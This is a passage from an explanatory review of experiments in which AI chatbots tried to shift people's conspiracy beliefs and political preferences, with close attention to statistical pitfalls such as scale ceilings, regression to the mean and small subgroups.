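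How much a ceiling matters depends on which way the chatbot argues. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person at 95 can move only 5 points if the chatbot argues for her view, but 95 if it argues against it. A small shift is therefore much better evidence of resistance when the chatbot argued against her.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean happens because people who answer 90 include more whose answer came out too high by chance than too low, so the group's average drops the second time. The size of the drop depends on the retest correlation *r*, which measures how closely people's second ratings follow their first when nothing has happened in between. *A New View of Statistics*, an online guide, gives a simple formula: scores move towards the mean by a fraction of 1 − *r*. In other words,

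expected second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

If the mean score is 50 and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.8, people who first score 90 will average 82 the second time (50 + 0.8 × 40). They drop 8 points on average without any persuasion, while people who start at 60 drop 2. Without a control group, people with extreme views could look four times as easy to persuade.

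Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the general result. If ratings are equally spread out both times, the correlation between the starting rating and the change is

−√((1 − r) / 2)

which is −0.32 when *r* is 0.8. They warn against misreading such a correlation in medicine, where a treatment for high blood pressure can seem to work best for the patients who started highest.

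Regression to the mean should have pulled people at 1 and 7 towards the middle in the self-driving car study, but their answers stayed stable. This suggests that the retest correlation was very high. Their attitudes could have been firm, but they also answered the same four questions twice within about ten minutes and may have remembered their answers. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *The AI's Poker Face*, a voice-chat experiment about feminism, by asking only one question on the topic and adding unrelated ones about social media and climate change.

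Regression to the mean becomes easier to see over a longer gap. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5, so it pushed people in the direction that regression would take them anyway. For comparison, the same people rated other acts before and after chatting about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. These control ratings showed no significant change after five minutes. Two weeks later, the control ratings that had started above 5 had fallen, although nobody had argued against them. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed down but did not fall significantly further.

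### Samples cut at the midpoint

Some studies recruit only people on one side of an issue. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, excluded participants who rated their own conspiracy theory below the midpoint. This makes sense if the aim is to weaken a belief, but choosing people for their high first ratings causes regression to the mean. If a population's ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the upper half averages 66 on the first rating. With a retest correlation of 0.8, the same people average about 63 on the second.

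A control group chosen in the same way corrects for this drop. However, in the upper half of the scale, people with more extreme attitudes are also farther from a message at 0, so researchers can separate the effects of extremity and distance only by varying the position the chatbot argues for.

### Points or share of the distance

Suppose a chatbot argues for position 0 and moves people at 60 and people at 95 by 12 points each, compared with a control group. Measured in points, the two groups look equally easy to persuade. But as a share of their distance from the message, the people at 60 moved 20 percent and the people at 95 only 13 percent, so the people at 95 look more resistant. If the people at 95 had moved 19 points instead, the shares would be equal, but people with extreme views would look easier to persuade when measured in points.

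Measuring shifts in points is more useful for asking where people end up, such as whether they cross the midpoint. To test weighted averaging, it is more useful to measure the share of the distance to the message that people moved, because equal shares mean that they gave the message equal weight. These shares become erratic when people start close to the message, where a one-point change can be half the distance.

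In one analysis, Teng and colleagues divided by the starting rating instead of the distance, which causes a different problem. On their index, a rise from 2 to 3 scores 0.5, while a fall from 8 to 7 scores 0.125, although both are movements of one point towards the chatbot's position. The index also scores a drift from 8 to 7 as +0.125 after a persuasive conversation but −0.125 after a neutral control conversation, so regression to the mean could create a difference by itself. Their comparison of ratings that started on the same side of 5 avoids this.

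### Extreme people and committed people

A rating of 7 measures only how extreme an attitude is, and extremity was only weakly related to strength in Taber and Lodge's experiments. Sun and Wang, however, describe the people at 1 and 7 as differing in "initial attitude strength".

Sun and Wang asked participants how important, relevant and valuable the topic was to them. They used the answers to adjust their other comparisons, not to test whether people who cared more changed their attitudes less. Such a test would compare people who gave the same starting rating but differed in how much they cared.

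### What a control group and a better model can fix

Clifton and Clifton recommend the usual regression, which adjusts for the starting rating but assumes that the treatment has the same effect at every starting position. That is exactly what is in question here, so researchers add a term that multiplies the starting rating by the group:

final rating = a + b × start + c × group + e × (group × start)

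Here *group* is 1 for people the chatbot argued with and 0 for the control group. The persuasive effect on someone who starts at *s* is c + e × s. If *e* is zero, the chatbot moves everyone by the same number of points.

In the invented example below, ratings regress towards a mean of 50 with a correlation of 0.8, and the chatbot shifts everyone by 10 points in whichever direction it argues.

| | Start at 60 | Start at 90 |
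|---|---|---|
| Control group, final rating | 58 | 82 |
| Chatbot argues for a lower rating, final rating | 48 | 72 |
| Raw change | −12 | −18 |
| Effect compared with control | −10 | −10 |
| Chatbot argues for a higher rating, final rating | 68 | 92 |
| Raw change | +8 | +2 |
| Effect compared with control | +10 | +10 |

Judging by the raw changes, people who start at 90 seem to hardly respond when the chatbot argues for a higher rating, and to respond more than anyone else when it argues for a lower one. Comparing these changes with the control group's corrects both impressions.

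Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, used a similar model in an experiment with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to invest or give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. Talking to the standard chatbot lowered the final answer by 0.11 standard deviations among people leaning towards a higher answer, and raised it by 0.10 among those leaning towards a lower one. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would equally affect people who didn't talk to the chatbot.

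If the conversation merely made answers more erratic, a ceiling could still produce a shift, because answers near the end of the scale could move only inwards. Conlon and Schwardmann found some sign of this in decisions with just two options. In the other tasks, most answers were well away from the ends, and the effect did not depend significantly on how close to the ends they were. We still can't learn about extremity from their model, because participants reported only which way they were leaning, not how far.

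Adding the extra term leaves several problems unsolved. It can't recover changes that the scale was too short to record. It also compares one end of the scale with the other, so if people at both ends move 4 points and people in the middle move 12, *e* can be close to zero. Researchers can detect that pattern by adding a term for distance from the midpoint or by comparing bands of the scale. Chance errors in the starting rating also shrink the measured difference in persuasion. With a retest correlation of 0.8, a 10-point difference between people whose settled views are at 60 and 90 becomes about 8 points between people who answered 60 and 90. Researchers randomly assign conversations, not starting positions, so age, knowledge or certainty could explain a difference in persuasion between people at 60 and 90.

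The self-driving car study had no group without a conversation, so it can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of answering twice. However, Sun and Wang assigned the four chatbots at random, so it would be fair to compare people who started at 7 and talked to a balanced chatbot with those who started at 7 and talked to an adaptive one. People at the ends of the scale gave nearly the same answers before and after a short conversation with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them, but this doesn't show whether they would have resisted one that argued against them.

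### Too few people at the ends

Small samples are an even bigger problem when comparing the effects in two groups than when measuring the effect in one, because the difference between two effects combines the errors of both. Even with about 10,000 decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the standard error (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) was 0.023 for people leaning one way, 0.026 for people leaning the other, and 0.035 for the difference between the two effects.

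In the earlier example, each group has 1,000 people, a tenth of them hold extreme views, and the standard deviation is 30 points. If the chatbot truly moves most people by 12 points and people with extreme views by 6, the experiment has about a 27 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two shifts. Including the starting rating in the model raises this chance to about 60 percent if the retest correlation is 0.8, because the starting rating accounts for much of the variation in final ratings.

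Researchers can also wrongly infer resistance when they test each group separately. Suppose moderates move 12 points, with a margin of error of 3, and people with extreme views move 8, with a margin of 9. Only the moderates' shift is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that people with extreme views resisted. The shifts differ by 4 points, with a margin of error of more than 9, so the two groups may well have moved equally far.

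Sun and Wang calculated that they needed at least 128 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between the chatbot's stance and its tone. This calculation didn't cover interactions with a person's starting position. Each chatbot talked to an average of 56 people, only some of whom started at 1 or 7.

### Answering to please the researcher

Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. A control group that chats with the AI about pets doesn't remove this problem, because a chatbot that argues against a carbon tax makes the study's purpose much more obvious. Demand could make the measured shift at the extremes either larger or smaller. Someone at 95 can drop 10 points to be agreeable and still be a strong supporter, or she may keep her rating because she doesn't want to seem fickle.

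Mummolo and Peterson tested for the problem in 2019 with more than 12,000 participants. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports that telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. This is reassuring about survey experiments in general, but it may not hold for long conversations with a chatbot.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used voting records to check whether participants were giving answers to please the researchers, and chatbot studies could do the same. The records showed that 28 percent of participants had falsely said they voted in the 2024 US election. People who wanted to look good should have been the most likely to give a pleasing answer, but the effect on political positions was nearly the same for those who had misreported voting as for those who had answered accurately.

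Participants are less likely to guess a study's purpose when the persuasion is covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation against a person's view moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, far more than eight weeks of covert persuasion did. Demand effects may explain part of the gap, but the open conversation also kept people on the topic, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to demand.

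### A checklist for claims about extreme views

- Did the chatbot argue against the person's view, and how far away was its position?
- How much room did the scale leave in that direction, and how many people started at the very end?
- Was there a control group with the same starting positions, and did it answer at the same times?
- Whom did the researchers exclude because of their first rating?
- Does the conclusion hold both in points and as a share of the distance to the message?
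- Did the researchers measure certainty, importance or moral conviction, or only an extreme rating?
- Did they test the difference between extreme and moderate people directly, and how large is its margin of error?
- Could participants tell which answer the researchers hoped for?

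## Can a chatbot weaken entrenched conspiracy beliefs?

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people with bad intentions. Psychologists have often treated belief in these theories as a standard example of resistance to evidence. The usual explanation is that the theories meet a need for control, certainty or belonging, so believers want to keep them and explain away contrary evidence. Earlier attempts at correction seemed to confirm this. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 273 results that found an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations, though some of that work tested people chosen at random, whether or not they believed the theory.

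The researchers suspected that these attempts failed for a simpler reason, which is that a general rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced a particular person. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same one for different reasons. In a debunking dialogue, the chatbot answers the person's own reasons with evidence.

### The 2024 experiments

The first experiment ran in January 2024 with American adults from an online survey panel. Of the 1,055 who completed the opening questions, about 72 percent described a conspiracy theory they believed. Software randomly assigned 60 percent of these believers to discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to "very effectively persuade" them to give it up. The rest talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.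 The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes, but the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, so people read a good deal of evidence.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval: 13.8 to 19.7). The treated group's average fell from about 84 to about 66. Most of the treated group still leaned towards believing their theory, but 27 percent had dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

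Participants in this experiment had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the list might have suggested theories to them. Costello and colleagues left the list out of the second experiment. They also asked more neutrally whether people found any such theory compelling, and disabled pasting to stop participants from submitting a chatbot's answers. The effect was smaller, at 12.3 points, with an interval from 10.1 to 14.7.

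Two findings count against the idea that people gave way to a confident chatbot whatever it told them. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of the chatbot's 128 claims in a sample of conversations as true and one as misleading. Belief also fell more for less plausible theories, by about 16 points for the least plausible and about 5 for a more plausible group that included some true statements. The 5-point drop could be due to chance. About 1 percent of participants in the second experiment named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. Their belief did not fall, but there were too few of them for a useful estimate. These comparisons between theories are weaker than randomised ones because people who believe implausible theories may differ from others in many ways.

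The change also spread to other theories. In the first experiment, belief in theories that people had endorsed but not discussed fell by 9.4 points after the debunking dialogue and by 3.3 points in the control group.

### Starting belief, importance and general mindset

Costello and colleagues looked at entrenchment in three ways, and the results differ.

They first compared people by starting belief and found that the size of the effect depended on it, in a relation they describe as a U-shaped curve. Their text doesn't make clear where the reductions were largest. If the U describes the change in belief, which is what they plotted, and reductions count as negative numbers, the largest reductions were in the middle of the range, at around 75. If it describes the size of the effect, they were at the ends, near 50 and 100. Either way, the curve mattered little, because it explained only 0.2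 percent more of the variation in final ratings. It also covers only the upper half of the scale.

In a small supplementary sample of 101 people, belief fell by 11 points overall and by 12 points among the 57 who started at 90 or above. The strongest believers may therefore change about as much as others, but this sample had no control group to correct for regression to the mean.

The importance people placed on their theory had a clearer effect, and those who rated it more important changed less. Among people who gave the highest rating, belief fell by 5.8 points, less than half the average reduction in either experiment. The interval for that estimate ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the evidence that these people changed at all is much weaker than the evidence for the average believer.

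Costello and colleagues' third measure was general conspiratorial mindset, based on how strongly people believed the 15 listed theories. People in the top tenth believed nearly all of them. Their belief in the theory they discussed still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between their drop and everyone else's was not statistically significant.

Trust predicted the effect more consistently than most other traits. People who trusted generative AI changed their beliefs more, as did people who trusted institutions. This fits an older finding by Aronson and colleagues that a message far from a person's own view is less persuasive when its source lacks credibility.

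The participants in these experiments were sure of a conspiracy theory and willing to discuss it for pay. Costello and colleagues note that they did not test people who take part in conspiracy groups or events, and that few entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

### The errors in the data

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave the authors its Newcomb Cleveland Prize for this paper. Four months later the journal issued its expression of concern. According to Phelan, the authors had told *Science* that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match the ones in the analysis code, and that a mistake in merging files had added spliced rows to the public dataset. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings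 or conclusions would change.

On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After screening, the corrected data cover 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The accepted manuscript had given inconsistent totals, with 2,190 believers in the abstract but samples of 774 and 1,553, or 2,327 people, in the methods section.

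The archive's revised summary still reports a reduction of about 20 percent and says it extends to people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The more detailed effect sizes above come from the original manuscript, so the correction may have changed their exact values. The average effects are large enough that a modest change in the sample should matter little. The result for people who rated their theory extremely important is more sensitive to such a change, because its interval came within a third of a point of zero.

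Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not part of the team, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The article doesn't give sample sizes or effects for those experiments. In another project, *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, researchers built a chatbot that prompted people to reflect on the uncertainties in their conspiracy beliefs. Believers held those beliefs less strongly afterwards.

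*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined different data, from a public website where anyone can argue with a version of the debunking chatbot. The site had drawn more than 30,000 visitors since September 2024, though most did not finish a conversation. Among those who did and who shared their data, 61 percent became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings, given by 9 percent, was 100 before the conversation and 100 after it.

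The site has no control group, so these figures can't show how many people the chatbot persuaded or made more certain of their beliefs. The 17 percent may include people who experienced a backlash, but it also includes people who used the slider carelessly or were joking. Dollman kept people who started below 50 in the data, and 6 percent of users both started and ended at 0, so they had no belief to weaken. The visitors were also unusual, since 68 percent leaned Democratic and more had doctorates than had stopped at a high school diploma. The website does show that average belief can fall even when a large group of people don't change their minds.

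### Republicans who doubted the 2020 election

Most participants in the 2024 experiments chose subjects such as the Kennedy assassination or aliens, which are central to few people's politics. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested a harder subject, claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Before the 2024 election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed those claims.

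In the first experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot that answered their claims with evidence, and others talked to one that also tailored its arguments to their values. A third group talked to a chatbot that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to use reasons or evidence. Compared with this third chatbot, the evidence chatbot lowered belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.7 points and certainty about participants' own fraud claims by 4.1 points. The chatbot that also tailored its arguments to values lowered both by a little over 2 points, but these reductions were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

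The second experiment added a control conversation about cats and dogs. Compared with the control, evidence led to a 3.6-point drop in belief that fraud had decided the election and a 4.4-point drop in participants' certainty about their own claim. Contradicting participants without giving reasons had no significant effect on either. Participants were also no more confident afterwards that officials would count the 2024 votes fairly.

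According to the abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy*, the strongest deniers showed the largest decreases in belief, but the supplementary analyses do not support the idea that they were more open to persuasion. Hopkins and colleagues let the effect vary with starting belief along a flexible curve, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that effectiveness did not depend on starting belief. A simpler model of the first experiment did show a difference, but in the opposite direction. The evidence lowered the final rating by 1.4 points less for every additional ten points of starting belief.

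They also compared "die-hards" with everyone else. In the first experiment, the evidence lowered die-hards' certainty about their own claim by about 6 points and other people's by about 3. In the second, it lowered die-hards' certainty by about 3 points and other people's by about 5. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Regression to the mean could explain why the strongest deniers showed the largest decreases, since Hopkins and colleagues report that low starting scores tended to rise and high ones tended to fall.

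Dropouts could also have biased the first experiment. In the chat version, 15 percent of people who received evidence left before the end, compared with 7 percent of those who received only contradiction. The result hardly changed when Hopkins and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had kept their starting belief.

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, reports almost no change on the same subject. Fifteen people had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT challenged claims of widespread fraud, while ten others discussed the best genre of music. The median change was zero on every measure in both groups. Conway concludes that brief factual rebuttals rarely dislodge beliefs rooted in mistrust or partisan identity.

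The experiment included only 25 people, too few to support that conclusion. Comparing final ratings between groups of 15 and 10 has about an even chance of missing an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the second 2024 experiment. It would miss an effect of 0.24, which Hopkins and colleagues found for certainty about people's own claims, about nine times in ten. The median could also be zero even if a few people changed their views a lot. Conway also reports that the chatbot sometimes strayed from its instructions or made unsupported claims, so participants may not all have received the same treatment.

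### Antisemitic theories and attitudes toward Jews

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old, and people who believe them often dislike Jews in general, so prejudice may help sustain these beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether facts could still weaken them. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a conspiracy theory they endorsed, and a second talked to it about working from home. A third only read a statement that researchers had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

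The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation, close to the 2024 result for ordinary conspiracy theories. It also lowered belief by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. The second comparison helps rule out the explanation that participants were trying to please the researchers, since people who read the statement could tell just as easily which answer the researchers wanted.

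Participants' reasons for their beliefs varied as much as Costello and colleagues had expected. The Great Replacement theory holds that a hidden group is deliberately replacing white populations. Of the claims participants made in support of it, 60 percent were each made by only one person, so a prepared leaflet would not have addressed most of them.

The dialogue was somewhat less effective at reducing belief among people who most strongly believed the six theories overall, and among those who began with a less favourable view of Jews. Rabb and colleagues found a different pattern for favourability itself, which is an attitude rather than a belief. The dialogue did not change favourability on average, but among the 266 people who started below 50 on the 100-point scale, it rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group (interval 3.5 to 11.2).

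The control group started from the same low ratings, which rules out regression to the mean, and Rabb and colleagues had preregistered the comparison. The 266 people make up only about a fifth of the sample, so their 7-point gain adds about 1.6 points to the overall average. The overall effect was 0.95 points, so there is no sign of a gain among the other participants. One plausible reason is that people who already viewed Jews favourably did not base their attitude on the theory, so correcting it gave them nothing to revise. Their ratings also had less room to rise.

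### Theories that are only a few days old

A new conspiracy belief could be easier to change than an old one, because the person has had less time to defend it and build other beliefs on it, or harder, because investigators have not yet collected the evidence against it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models could reduce such new beliefs shortly after two attacks: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial views of the event.

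Half of the participants talked with versions of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. The others either discussed cats and dogs or read a list of 15 checked facts. The first group's conversations lowered conspiracy belief by 7.0 points after the Trump attack and 7.5 after the Kirk killing, compared with the chat about cats and dogs. They also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, which suggests that responding to people's own reasons helps even when facts are scarce.

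Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the chatbot relied less on facts and more on advice to be cautious and check sources. The conversation did not raise trust in the official explanation of that attack, but it raised trust in the explanation of the Kirk killing by about 5 points. In 34 conversations about Kirk, the chatbot wrongly told people he was alive. The researchers kept those conversations in their main analysis, and leaving them out changed the results little.

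The results for starting belief were again mixed. For every ten points of extra starting belief, the reduction was about 1.6 points larger in the Kirk experiment and 0.4 points smaller in the Trump experiment, and only the Kirk result was statistically significant. Combining the two, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a reduction about 0.8 points larger, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. This is close to what weighted averaging predicts. If people start at 65 on average and move 7.5 points towards a message at 0, they give the message a weight of about 0.12, so ten points of extra distance should add 1.2 points of movement. The results also fit a rule that everyone moves the same number of points.

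The newer beliefs weakened less than the older ones had in 2024, so being new did not make them especially easy to change. But the results are only loosely comparable, because Costello, Rabb and colleagues included people whose answers a language model had classed as only possibly conspiratorial, used different chatbots, and counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged.

### What could explain the different results?

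The table gives the effects in points, compared with an unrelated conversation unless it states otherwise.

| Experiment | Reduction in belief | People with stronger beliefs or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, own theory (original figures) | 16.8 and 12.3 | About 6 at the highest importance, about 9 in the most conspiratorial tenth |
| Hopkins and colleagues, election fraud, second experiment | 3.6 (fraud decided the election), 4.4 (own claim) | No reliable difference by starting belief |
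| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic theories | 13.1 | Smaller among the most conspiratorial and the most hostile to Jews |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Trump attack | 7.0 | No significant difference by starting belief |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Kirk killing | 7.5 | Somewhat larger at higher starting belief |
| Conway, election fraud | Median change of zero, no unrelated effect estimated | Too few people to compare |

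Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating a high rating as a deep commitment. Among people who already leaned towards a theory, the starting rating was a weak predictor of how far they would move. Its effect was slight in 2024, absent or inconsistent in the election experiments, and positive in only one of the two experiments on recent attacks. People tended to change less if the theory was important to them or if they believed a whole family of antisemitic theories.

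A rating near 100 may also overstate how sure people are. Under Bayes' rule, a drop from 70 to 58 requires evidence that is about 1.7 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. The same 12-point drop from 95 to 83 requires a ratio of about 3.9, and no evidence could move someone who was 100 percent certain. If people who start at 95 fall by about as many points as people who start at 70, they either found the evidence more than twice as strong or were less sure than their ratings implied. The second seems more likely. Dollman found answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100, as if people were choosing between "false", "unsure" and "true".

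Starting ratings don't explain the small effects on election denial, because they were not unusual in those experiments. A lack of evidence can't explain them either, since courts and auditors had examined the 2020 election at length. In the 2024 experiments, belief in election-fraud theories fell by 10.6 points (interval 5.5 to 15.7), compared with 4.4 points for people's own claims in the later study. Chance could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

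People in the 2024 experiments could name any theory, so those who picked the election were a small, self-selected group. Hopkins and colleagues recruited Republicans and gave all of them the election as the topic, at a time when another election was approaching and their candidate was still disputing the last one. For these participants, giving up the claim might have meant siding with the other party. This could plausibly explain the smaller effect, but nobody in these experiments randomly varied the political stakes or compared the same people on a partisan theory and a neutral one.

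Other teams also need to run these tests. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored all the larger experiments in the table. Their list, *Human-AI dialogue research*, includes other similar studies, such as *Just the facts*, which varied the features of the dialogue across eight groups. Shared methods make the results easier to compare, but a shared flaw, such as a screening rule that favours people who are open to persuasion, would affect them all.

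## Do people with firm political views move as much as people near the middle?

The evidence on preferences between candidates or policies is less direct than the evidence on conspiracy theories, but chatbots have shifted people at both ends of political scales. In some experiments, these people moved about as many points as people nearer the middle, or more. In others they moved less, sometimes only because their ratings were already at the end of the scale and could not go any further.

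### Three elections

The largest study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. The team includes Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the conspiracy experiments. In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and were then randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. Participants named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, and discussed it with the chatbot for three rounds. The researchers gave the chatbot each participant's rating and voting plans, and instructed it to be positive, respectful and fact-based.

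The Canadian experiment, with 1,530 people, and the Polish one, with 2,118, were similar but covered only policy. Some participants in these experiments talked to chatbots with restrictions, such as a ban on using facts. The candidate preference figures here are for the unrestricted chatbots.

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, the researchers write that they told participants the AI was neutral and the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. This contradicts Nature Asia's report that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Telling participants the AI was neutral made them less likely to change their answers to please the researchers, although they could still infer the aim from a chatbot that kept praising one candidate.

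The election experiments had no neutral control group, so the main estimate is the gap between the final ratings of people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides. This gap was 2.9 points in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

This gap combines the effects of two chatbots, each arguing for a different candidate. For people near the ends of the scale, nearly all of it must come from the chatbot that argued against their candidate, because the other one could hardly raise their support. In the US regression, the gap was about 3.7 points for people one standard deviation towards Trump and 2.1 points for people one standard deviation towards Harris, a statistically significant difference. Many participants had answered 0 or 100, so these figures roughly show how far each candidate's supporters moved when a chatbot argued for the other candidate. The gaps were 11.2 and 8.9 points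 in Canada, and 12.1 and 7.8 in Poland, again larger for supporters of the more right-wing candidate, but those differences could be due to chance. All of these results compare the two ends of the scale, so they don't show whether people in the middle moved more than either group.

### Supporters and opponents of the chatbot's candidate

Lin and colleagues also compared ratings before and after the conversation. In all three countries, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further towards that candidate than people who initially supported them.

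The rating scale's upper limit explains at least part of this. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers acknowledge that most initial supporters started at or very near it. Two reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, had suggested leaving out anyone who already gave the chatbot's candidate the highest possible rating. The researchers offered to add that analysis but preferred to estimate the effect on opponents separately, since opponents all had plenty of room to move.

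Regression to the mean also exaggerates the difference. Among Trump supporters, it makes the pro-Trump chatbot look weaker and the pro-Harris chatbot look stronger. The starting rating, the assigned chatbot, and the topic or strategy of the conversation together accounted for 94 percent of the variation in final ratings in the US and about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. This implies retest correlations of roughly 0.97 and 0.89. At those correlations, someone who starts 40 points from the average would drift back toward it by about 1 point in the US and 4 points in the other two countries. The true drift is probably smaller, because differences in how people respond to the chatbots also weaken the correlation.

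The same two problems affect the results on voting plans. Each chatbot also tried to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. In Canada, Mark Carney's supporters who had put their chance of voting below 100 percent raised it by 5.4 points after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who had answered 100 lowered it by 1.2 points. The chatbot probably did not discourage these voters, and Lin and colleagues attribute a similar drop in Poland to regression to the mean.

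But a ceiling can't explain why the opposing chatbot barely lowered the ratings of voters who began at 100 percent, since those ratings had the whole scale to fall. Among Trump supporters who began at 100 percent, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up only 0.8 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among Harris supporters who began at 100 percent, the equivalent gap was 0.5 points.

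One reviewer worried that a move from 100 to 98 means little in an election. The researchers had also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Compared with the opposing chatbot, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share choosing Trump by 2.2. In Canada, the increases were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. So at least some people changed their choice or made one for the first time.

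Lin and colleagues argue that their results contradict theories of motivated reasoning, which they take to predict that unwelcome facts will have little effect. The results count against a general backlash, because arguments for the candidate people opposed moved them towards that candidate on average. They don't rule out the milder bias in Gerber and Green's model, because the election experiments can't show how far an unbiased voter would have moved. Comparing opponents with supporters doesn't solve this, because supporters had so little room to move further towards their candidate.

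### A ballot measure on psychedelics

Lin and colleagues avoided most of these problems in an experiment on a less prominent issue. Shortly before the 2024 election, 501 people rated their support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The chatbot tried to persuade strong opponents to vote yes and strong supporters to vote no, and each group had its own control group. For people with less extreme views, the side the chatbot argued for was chosen at random.

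| Starting position | People | Comparison | Difference in support (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | 99 | Arguments for "yes" against control | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Less extreme | 193 | Arguments for "yes" against arguments for "no" | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters | 209 | Arguments for "no" against control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The figure for the middle group again combines the effects of both chatbots. If they were equally persuasive, each moved this group by about 11 points. On that assumption, strong opponents moved at least as far as people in the middle, and strong supporters moved about half as far.

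Scale limits can't explain this, because the chatbot argued both extreme groups away from their own end of the scale. Regression to the mean can't either, because each group had a control group with similar starting positions. The difference between strong opponents and strong supporters is 9.3 points, with a margin of error of almost exactly the same size. On a second question, about legalising psychedelics in general, strong opponents moved 17.2 points and strong supporters moved 5.1, a much larger difference than chance would usually produce.

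The groups compare differently if we measure how far people moved as a share of their starting distance from the position the chatbot argued for. Suppose that distance was about 90 points for people in the extreme groups and about 50 for people in the middle. Strong opponents would then have moved 16 percent of the way, strong supporters 6 percent and people in the middle 23 percent. Weighted averaging with the same weight for everybody doesn't fit these figures. People in the extreme groups gave the arguments less weight, but strong opponents started so far away that they still moved as many points as anyone.

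Opponents of legalisation may have moved more than supporters because they knew less about the subject, or because the model had better arguments for one side. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but Frantzi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. All but a control group then talked for about ten minutes with a voice version of GPT-4o, which either maintained that feminism had not gone far enough, maintained that it had gone too far, or had no assigned position. The control group made a short recording of their own views instead.

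The chatbots assigned a position moved people in the intended direction, but the pro-feminist one moved them further. Even the chatbot with no assigned position moved people towards feminism. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased towards feminism and so produced more persuasive arguments for it. If so, an experiment could make people on one side of an issue seem easier to persuade when both sides are equally open, simply because the model produces better arguments against one side's view. To guard against this, researchers can use the same arguments on people with extreme and moderate views on the same side of an issue and compare the results.

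### Why was the effect smaller in the US election?

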